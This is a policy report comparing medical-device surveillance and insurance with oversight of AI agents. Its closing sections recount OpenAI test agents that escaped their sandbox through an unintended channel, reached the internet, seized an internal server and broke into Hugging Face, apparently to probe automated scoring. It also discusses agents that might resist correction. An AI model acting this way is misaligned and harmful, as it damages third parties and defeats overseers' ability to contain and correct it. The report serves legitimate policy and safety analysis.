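The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug. The system for learning about such faults has six parts, the last of them European:

1. Injury reports: the hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. It need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Patients and doctors can also report.
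2. A public database: the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, where its staff and outside researchers can look for similar cases.
3. Unique device identifiers: a code on the label gives the pump's manufacturer and model, and often its production lot.
4. Registries: for some devices, mostly implants, a registry records each operation and any later operation to replace the device.
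5. Ordered studies: the FDA can make a manufacturer study a device that is already on sale.
6. Periodic reports: in the EU, manufacturers of medium-risk and high-risk devices must regularly reassess benefits and risks. They must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device.

Injury reports are passive surveillance, because the regulator waits for someone to notice a problem, suspect the device and send a report. In active surveillance, researchers search health records, insurance claims and registries for problems that may have gone unreported. They might find that patients treated with one model of pump spend longer in intensive care.

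Congress told the FDA in 2012 to build an active surveillance system for devices. Twelve years later, the agency was preparing to start with two types of device, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The FDA put the cost at $8 million a year but planned to spend $5 million of its own budget. Hospitals and insurers also seldom record device identifiers, and the FDA has no power to make them. In pilot projects without identifiers, researchers took much longer to work out which patients had which device, and sometimes could not find enough patients.

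### How many injuries go unreported

Early checks found that the passive reporting system missed most device problems. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987) reported that hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems with defective equipment. A study of ten hospitals in a later GAO review found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of device problems. Congress has since required hospitals to report, so these figures do not describe the current system.

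Recent surveys still suggest that many health workers who encounter harm involving a device never report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered such harm, but only 17% had ever reported any. The results varied widely between surveys, and the two averages come from slightly different sets of surveys.

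Many reports also arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% between one and six months, and 9.1% after more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the FDA could reduce late reporting considerably by dealing with a few companies.

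More than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, according to *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release about the paper. That total appears to include about 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

Even complete and timely reports would not show which devices are most dangerous. From 2008 to 2017, the FDA received reports that potentially linked devices to more than 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths. But *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026), a study of heart catheters, points out that MAUDE does not record how often doctors use each device. As with the Autopilot crashes, the rate of harm can't be calculated from the count alone.

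### Metal-on-metal hips

Registries solve this problem by counting successful operations as well as failures. Their best-known test was the ASR, an artificial hip from Johnson & Johnson's DePuy. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and as the parts wore, they released cobalt and chromium particles that could destroy the surrounding tissue. Surgeons implanted the ASR in about 93,000 people between 2003 and 2010, according to *High revision rates*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry.

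One version of the ASR hip implant replaced the whole joint, and the other, a resurfacing implant, capped the top of the thighbone. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian registry data showing that 10.9% of ASR resurfacing implants needed revision (a further operation, usually to replace parts of the implant) within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing implants.

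A single surgeon could easily miss that difference. A surgeon with 20 ASR patients would expect about two revisions, compared with about one for an ordinary implant. But about 19% of surgeons with 20 ordinary-implant patients would also see two or more revisions, and about a third of those with 20 ASR patients would see one or none. Across 1,000 patients, a registry would record about 109 revisions instead of 40, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

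The Australian registry flags an implant if its revision rate is at least twice that of comparable devices, the difference is statistically significant, and independent surgeons agree. The Senate inquiry's official timeline and hearings show what followed:

- October 2006: the registry reported a higher revision rate for the resurfacing implant, but the difference was not yet significant.
- September 2007: the registry told the Australian regulator that the difference was now significant. Johnson & Johnson agreed to supply only surgeons who took extra training.
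- May 2008: the regulator's expert group reviewed the data and endorsed the training.
- September 2008: the registry warned about the full replacement too. The regulator began a review of whether its own process was fair to manufacturers, which lasted until July 2009.
- December 2009: Johnson & Johnson withdrew both versions in Australia.
- August 2010: DePuy recalled them worldwide.

The registry's warning soon led fifteen surgeons to give up the resurfacing implant rather than retrain, and its use in Australia fell sharply. *What is happening with hip replacement?*, an article in an Australian medical journal, counts the case as a success because Australia was the first country to recall the ASR. But the worldwide recall came almost three years after the registry found a significant problem.

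Part of the delay came from disagreement about the cause. In 2007, the Australian expert group thought the implant might be failing because it was difficult to fit, so the company offered training. The developer of an AI agent could similarly blame a customer's settings for a fault in its model. A registry can show that one product fails more often than others, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

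*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes a failure of the whole system in the UK. The registry for England and Wales reported in 2009 that 7.5% of ASR resurfacing implants had needed revision within three years, more than twice the accepted benchmark, but the regulator did not suspend the implant. In the regulators' defence, an Australian official told the Senate that withdrawing every implant with a high revision rate would also deprive patients of useful ones. This argument was weaker by 2009 than in 2007, because researchers had since published evidence that the design itself caused the wear.

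Healio (2010) reported that when DePuy announced the recall, the company said earlier registry data, trials and complaints had shown the ASR performing in line with similar implants. DePuy changed its position because new data from the registry for England and Wales showed five-year revision rates of 12% for the resurfacing implant and 13% for the full replacement. The Health Sciences Authority's *Recall of medical devices* gives a rate of 2.9% for hip replacements overall. The company's account is hard to reconcile with the Australian warnings of 2007 to 2009, but it does show that complaints had done little to establish whether the ASR performed worse than similar implants.

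Registry data later showed that the problem extended beyond one brand. In *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements*, Smith, Dieppe and colleagues (2012) examined 402,051 operations and compared the 31,171 that used these implants with those that used other types. In younger women, 6.1% of metal-on-metal implants of one size needed revision within five years, compared with 1.6% of a metal-and-plastic implant. The researchers concluded that surgeons should stop using the metal-on-metal implants.

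Registries can also miss complications and operations. In *Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice*, a study of heart devices at one university hospital, 59 of 171 patients had major complications within a year, but the national registry had reports for only nine. *Results of 189 wrist replacements* found that Norway's joint register contained 97% of hip replacements but only 52% of wrist replacements, perhaps because wrist surgeons perform few replacements and are less used to reporting them.

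### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices help doctors interpret scans. Nearly all reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure does not require a prospective trial, meaning one that follows new patients. As with cars, a recall can be a repair, such as a software fix.

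Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%), including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

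About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. But only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled in that first year, some more than once. Many devices were also too new to have had a later recall, which makes early recalls look more common.

The study does not prove that validation prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies' products may also be in wider use, which gives people more chances to find faults. The study used public summaries, so a device with no reported validation may still have been validated. It also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

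A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference between the first two groups shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features with a model that pulled weak effects towards zero. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain. Hardware mattered more, with recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined hardware and software, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

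Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices manufacturers published in 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled, which is just over half of all the recalled devices. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports. Doctors may also be unable to tell when such a device has caused harm. If both the software and the radiologist miss a tumour, nobody may ever connect the late diagnosis with the software.

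The problems most often reported for recalled devices involved how people used them. The same may be true of agents, since a deployer can give a well-tested agent a task or a login that its developer never expected.

### Approving updates in advance

A developer can update AI software much more often than a regulator can review it. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to provide three things:

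- a description of the changes they plan to make
- the methods they will use to develop, test and introduce each change
- an assessment of how the changes will affect the device's benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this is particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

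A similar plan for the hypothetical invoice agent could let its developer retrain the model to read new invoice layouts. Before each release, the agent would have to reject at least 990 of 1,000 forged invoices and accept at least 980 of 1,000 genuine ones. Adding price negotiation would require a new review. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may encourage developers to leave old agents unchanged to avoid new rules, and such a plan could reduce that incentive.

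No regulator approves ordinary business agents before sale, so a large customer would probably have to write the plan into its contract. The plan would work better for retraining the model than for replacing it. A new general-purpose model may change how the agent reads emails, uses tools and responds to hidden instructions, and a test of forged invoices would cover only some of those changes.

Each version needs monitoring even after advance approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* describes a heart pump whose manufacturer changed the design of one part in 2010. The pump was recalled in 2012 because that kind of part was coming loose, but the FDA's database does not show whether the design change caused the problem. An agent's developer could avoid this uncertainty by recording which version took each action.

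### What surveillance needs, and whether agents provide it

The hip registries worked because they recorded how many people had each implant, distinguished between models, and counted an unmistakable event that hospitals reported. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Hip implant | Invoice agent | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known denominator | Number of operations | Number of payments, if the developer hosts the agent | Number of conversations, but not of decisions based on them |
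| Identifiable units | Model and production lot | Versions of the model and harness, plus each firm's settings and memory | The same, plus what it has stored about each user |
| A recognisable injury | Another operation | A missing payment, but perhaps not a small overpayment | Often none |
| Someone obliged to report | Hospital or manufacturer, depending on the country | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

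The denominator, total use, is easier to count for hosted agents than for most medical devices, because every payment passes through the developer's or vendor's software. Nobody has a comparable count for the 1,000 firms with downloaded copies. Their banks could count the payments if the agents had their own logins.

Frequent updates make the units harder to compare. Suppose the 7,000 hosted firms each make 50 payments a week, and one payment in 100,000 normally goes to the wrong account, for an average of 3.5 errors a week. If a new version doubles the error rate, the developer should expect seven, but a normal version would also produce seven or more in about 7% of weeks. Over three weeks, the new version would make about 21 errors where 10 or 11 are normal, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. A developer that releases a new version every week never gets three weeks of data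 on any version. It could keep some firms on the old version for longer and compare the two groups.

Even a serious injury can be hard to recognise. One ASR patient told the Senate inquiry that they had consulted many doctors over 15 months without suspecting the hip. They learned of metal poisoning from a television programme, and a blood test found very high levels of cobalt and chromium. Financial harm from an agent may be even harder to notice. If the invoice agent overpays 10,000 firms by €20 a month each, the overpayments total €2.4 million a year, but few firms would investigate a difference of €20.

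The EU's incident reporting rules mostly cover high-risk uses and the most capable models. Experience with medical devices suggests that extending them to ordinary agents would produce some reports, but many others would be late or never filed. Developers also have a reason to classify errors as the customer's mistake, much as DePuy responded to early failures by advising surgeons to change their technique.

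### Whether logs make agents easier to watch than implants

Agents are much easier to monitor than implants because software can record everything they do. A hip implant has no sensor to detect that it is shedding metal, so surveillance depends on a patient feeling pain and a surgeon operating again. A hosted agent's log builds up without anyone deciding to file a report. The developer could compare logs from thousands of firms the same day, whereas the ASR hip's failures took years to appear.

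The objection is that a log records actions without showing whether they did any harm. Paying a forger and paying a real supplier can produce identical entries. A hip registry avoids this problem by linking the original operation to a later one on the same patient, whereas a log by itself contains only the equivalent of the original operation.

When an AI agent makes payments, records of how those payments turned out often exist outside the agent's own logs. Banks record which payments customers later dispute, and accounting systems record refunds and corrections. If customers disputed 10 of 50,000 payments made by one version of the agent and 40 of 50,000 made by the next, the developer would have good reason to stop the newer version. To match disputes to versions, the agent's records and the bank's would need a common payment number, just as health records need device identifiers.

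The companies would not have to pool all their data. In the FDA's planned system, each hospital group analyses its own patient records and shares only the totals. Banks could do the same with disputed payments, as long as they all defined a dispute the same way.

A firm could find errors that nobody disputes by checking a random sample of payments against its contracts, including payments that look normal. If 1% of payments are slightly too high, a careful check of 1,000 should find about ten. This takes staff time, but it can find faults that neither complaints nor automatic alarms would reveal.

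Advice is much harder to follow up than payments. If a personal assistant persuades someone to put off seeing a doctor, its log may contain the whole conversation, while any harm appears months later in a medical record. Researchers could connect the log to the record only if the user agreed, and many people would reasonably refuse.

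## Insurance and liability for agents in service

Few firms have a legal duty to report the harm their agents do, but an insured firm has to report a loss for its insurer to pay. Insurers can therefore learn of harms that regulators miss. Most business policies run for a year, so an insurer can demand new safeguards at each renewal, even for an agent the firm has long used. Insurers can do both without a new law or access to the model.

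### How an insurer can change what a firm does

Insurance against other people's claims depends on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. If the invoice agent emails a supplier's contract to a forger, the supplier may sue the firm, and the firm may try to recover the money from the developer. A company that could lose such a case has a reason to buy insurance. Firms can also insure against their own losses, such as money the agent pays to a forger.

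Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of losing €200,000 to a forger. Its expected loss is €4,000 a year, and an insurer might charge €6,000 to cover that loss and its own costs. If staff confirmed every new bank account by phone, the chance would fall to 0.5% and the expected loss to €1,000. The insurer could then cut the premium by €3,000, and the firm would save money if the calls cost less than that.

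An uninsured firm already has the same €3,000 incentive to make the calls. Insurance removes that incentive by shifting the loss to the insurer, unless the insurer checks that the firm makes the calls and rewards it for doing so. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only where insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a firm's systems, require certain safeguards as a condition of cover, leave the firm to pay the first part of each loss, or refuse to insure it. These efforts can add the most where a firm underestimates its risk or could never pay for the harm on its own.

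An insurer's influence also depends on whether the firm can do without it:

- Voluntary cover leaves the choice to the firm, so a careless firm can avoid an insurer's demands by going uninsured.
- Compulsory cover makes insurance a legal condition of operating, as it is for most drivers. An insurer that refuses cover can then keep a company out of business.
- A state-backed pool pays for losses too large for private insurers, with money from the government or from a levy on the industry.

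After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted building projects and grounded aircraft whose loans required it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Terrorism insurance in the United States then needed government support. If insurers withdrew from AI in a similar way, firms could be forced to switch off agents they depend on, whether or not those agents were faulty.

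### Exclusions and specialist policies in late 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained machine-based system able to create "content or responses", including text. The invoice agent would meet this definition because its model works by producing text.

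General liability insurance would not normally cover a payment that an agent made to a forger. The firm would claim on its crime or cyber policy instead, and a client that lost money through the firm's agent would probably claim on the firm's professional liability policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading in professional liability too. Cyber insurers are changing their policy wording because agents make it harder to define a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). For example, an agent might use its own valid login to pay a forger, without anyone having broken into the firm's systems.

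It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. A lawyer at Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, claims that many businesses have lost cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in the problem, but her claim is plausible because few firms reread a policy until they need it.

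Many other policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies in March 2026. Under these policies, the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes, but it has neither priced the risk nor asked for any safeguards. This "silent" cover compensates people without providing oversight. An exclusion ends the silent cover, but it leads to oversight only if the firm then buys a policy that explicitly covers agents.

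Such policies exist, generally with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Some come from new companies that also sell monitoring. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, says it will watch all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insuring that risk would give Harbor a strong reason to block forged payments, but this is still a plan from a company that had just raised $10 million.

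Insurers can also ask whether an agent meets a technical standard. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (a different ISO), requires reliability tests but sets no pass mark. AIUC-1, a standard for business agents, requires agents to reach minimum scores in quarterly tests. A standard like AIUC-1 could specify how many forged invoices the invoice agent may pay.

The AIUC-1 standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells agent insurance and employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and two co-authors. The paper discloses this and lists the standard's drawbacks as well as its strengths. One important gap is that AIUC-1 has no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model, so a certified invoice agent could still share a model fault with 9,999 others.

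In autumn 2026, the debate in Washington was more about liability than compulsory insurance. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such laws would give companies more reason to buy insurance, but a company could still risk going without it.

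### When one fault hits 10,000 firms

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing $5 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, about ten firms suffer one each year, at a total cost of $50 million. An insurer could cover the average cost by charging each firm $5,000 a year. More than 20 losses would occur in only about one year in 600, so an insurer with $100 million available could almost always pay.

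If the 0.1% is instead the chance that a single fault in a shared model hits every firm at once, the insurer's average cost is still $50 million a year. But it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $50 billion in the other year.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost in a typical year | About $50 million | Nothing |
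| Cost in a one-in-250 bad year | About $95 million | Nothing |
| Cost in the year of a shared fault | Does not arise | $50 billion |

Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling more policies, because good and bad luck tend to balance out. This doesn't work when the insured firms' agents share a fault, because doubling the number of firms then doubles the bill from $50 billion to $100 billion.

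Insurance that could pay every claim from the shared fault would be extremely expensive because of the reserves it requires. Suppose keeping money available for claims costs an insurer 5% a year. If the firms' losses are independent, the insurer needs $50 million on top of its premiums, which adds $250 to each firm's bill. For the shared fault, it must keep $50 billion available, which adds $250,000 per firm. Hardly anyone would pay $255,000 a year to insure against a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million.

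The table also shows how an insurer could overlook the problem. Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate their losses in a one-in-100 or one-in-250 year, but a one-in-1,000 fault would not appear in either figure. Insurers also need to estimate the cost of particular disasters, as they already do for large cyberattacks.

Actual agents fall between these extremes. They depend largely on three model providers, but each provider offers several models that can fail in different ways, and many software companies keep a second supplier ready. Insurers remain worried. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers.

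Unlike a hurricane, a model fault starts in a product that a developer controls, so an insurer could ask the developer to release each update to 5% of firms first. If the fault appeared there and the developer stopped the release, 500 firms would lose $2.5 billion in total. A staged release would not help if every version had contained the weakness for years before a forger found it.

For now, insurers mostly control this risk by keeping limits low and excluding large failures at model providers. To apply such an exclusion fairly, they have to know whether the model or the firm's own software caused a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model alone, which is possible only if the firm has kept detailed logs. An insurer could also cap its total payment for one event. With a cap of $500 million, each of the 10,000 firms would receive $50,000, or 1% of its loss.

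*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes private insurance for ordinary accidents and a public or pooled fund for shared faults. Nuclear law in much of Europe already combines layers of private and public funding. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together. This €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of a $50 billion loss.

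### The argument for compulsory cover

A developer has too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safety measure costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by just $10 million a year, which is less than the measure costs.

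If the law required $20 billion of insurance, the measure would cut the insurer's expected payments by $100 million a year. The measure would be worth buying if the insurer passed on even a third of this saving as a lower premium. This works only if the insurer can tell that the measure halves the risk.

Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout gives this problem as one of his main reasons for compulsory insurance, along with competitive pressure and overconfidence among founders. He would require only a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would stay within the company. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but it did not fund his article.

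Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes holding developers of dangerous systems liable even if they had taken reasonable care, and requiring them to carry insurance. Because nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, he would also let courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the developer had risked something much worse.

The argument is much weaker for the invoice agent. Trout finds that insurance has less to add for small risks and for products that harm their own buyers, because buyers can take their business elsewhere. A firm that loses €200,000 to a forger will complain, sue or change suppliers. But if an agent attacks a stranger's computers, the stranger has no business to take away.

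### What cyber insurance and nuclear power suggest

Critics of compulsory cover doubt that insurers would demand much of policyholders, and cyber insurance gives them good evidence. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers competing for customers had too little leverage to insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and premiums rose abruptly. Insurers have since agreed on some minimum protections, but only after paying for many attacks that those protections might have stopped.

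Cyber insurance also leaves most losses uncovered. Businesses that have it recover only 28% of their breach losses on average, and insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. AI insurance with low limits and many exclusions could leave most losses uncovered too.

Insurers may also keep what they learn to themselves. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped customers hide findings that could have been used against those customers in court. US law lets insurers pool claims data, but they often choose not to so that they can keep an advantage over competitors. Pooling can be valuable. Anaesthetists and their insurers began studying claims together after premiums rose in the 1970s, and by the 1990s deaths had fallen from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000, though other medical advances probably contributed.

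A legal requirement to buy insurance could make competition worse, because developers would look for the cheapest policy with the fewest conditions. A single mutual insurer would avoid this, and its members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of accidents. But the developers would then jointly own the organisation that set their safety conditions, so a regulator would have to make sure they didn't agree to be lenient with one another or use the conditions to keep out new competitors.

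#### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power offers more encouraging evidence. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of US nuclear operators to the insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. The operator of a power plant must buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share of the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. That brings the total to about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any losses above that.

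The insurers had very little data at first, but they estimated that a serious accident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and a later study found this roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated one in 20,000. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since fallen sharply, though government inspectors tightened their rules over the same period and deserve some of the credit.

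This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't price a new technology without a long record of losses. It is less convincing for agents, because they change quickly while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims may come from a much less capable product. Insurers could rely more on tests, such as running an agent on a thousand forged invoices, but no similar test can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

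The cap is harder to defend. Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million, so the United States has never tested the upper layers of coverage. Damage on the scale of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan would far exceed $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave more money for victims than unlimited liability does now. This argument is persuasive, provided that legislators don't base the cap on the premiums the industry is comfortable paying.

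The same paper proposes making the developer the only party victims could sue after an AI catastrophe, as nuclear law does with a plant's operator. This would avoid years of argument over who was at fault. But deployers choose an agent's tools and logins, so protecting them from lawsuits could give them less reason to choose carefully. For ordinary accidents, liability should stay with whichever company could have prevented the harm.

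### Who pays when a developer fails

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company's court filings blamed both high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Character.AI is not mainly an agent, but someone harmed by a bankrupt company's agent would face the same bankruptcy rules.

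Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, along with the costs of the case, and people with injury claims share what remains with other creditors. Suppose a failed developer's business sold for $30 million, lenders and case costs took $10 million, and the remaining claims came to $200 million. The $20 million left would pay each claimant ten cents on the dollar.

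Liability insurance can help because payouts generally go to injured people, not lenders. However, many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a failed developer stops paying premiums, someone who discovers an injury a year later may have no insurer to claim from. Compulsory insurance would therefore have to include run-off cover, which continues for several years after a company closes.

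Bankruptcy also often lets a buyer acquire a business free of old claims. A new owner of the invoice agent could keep serving the 7,000 hosted firms without owing them anything for earlier losses. Regulators can try to attach conditions to such a sale. Two days after Character.AI's filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to object but did not yet oppose a sale.

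### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing whether liability can change how OpenAI works. On 16 November 2026, the state sued the company over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state is suing under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public, and under California's ban on unfair business practices.

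California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices it is suing over (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The fact that other labs have the same problem may show that it is hard to solve, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

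These remedies would do little to compensate Hugging Face, but they could put more pressure on OpenAI than an ordinary claim for damages. California law bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases brought by the Attorney General, so OpenAI could not pass those costs on to an insurer.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that California's suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident. If the state wins, other developers that test similar models could face the same claim. Their insurers would then face a different kind of correlated loss, because one court ruling can raise the expected cost of many policies already sold.

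## Whether these measures would work on more capable agents

California's lawsuit concerns agents that OpenAI was still testing on its own computers, yet the company took nine days to connect them to the attack. Recall, rollback, monitoring and insurance usually begin even later, once an agent is in use. The argument that oversight can't safely wait that long depends on five premises about future agents. Each premise, if true, would make different measures fail.

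| Premise | Measures it would defeat | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may be hard to find | Monitoring, and any recall or rollback that depends on knowing where the agent runs | A victim's own insurance |
| They may run in copies that no one can reach | Recall and rollback | Checks by banks and other services the copies contact; insurance |
| They may act against correction | Recall, rollback, and monitoring that relies on the agent's own records | Controls outside the agent; insurance for limited losses |
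| They may do harm faster than institutions respond | Recall and rollback that wait for an official decision; incident reports due within days | Automatic limits; insurance for limited losses |
| They may be too useful to remove | Recall | Rollback of a single ability, monitoring, insurance |

Insurance would still work under most of these premises because an insurer can pay a claim without reaching the agent. But it only provides money, and no insurer could cover the largest losses.

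Not all five premises are necessary for the argument, because a recall fails if some copies can't be reached. But the harm must also be too large or too permanent to put right afterwards. If a hidden agent overcharges each firm by €20 a month, the firms can still be repaid even if it is found late.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on detection and speed comes from a break-in by two OpenAI models in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

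OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not intended them to have. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

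OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the unintended channel, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the tests and decide not to stop them |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server. They revoke the agents' credentials, block the routes they know about and restart the tests |
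| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model |
| 29 July | By this date, staff have found and shut down one more version from the same model family |

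#### Detection

These events are weaker evidence than they first seem for the premise that agents are hard to find. OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly traced it to the tests but failed to see how serious it was. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

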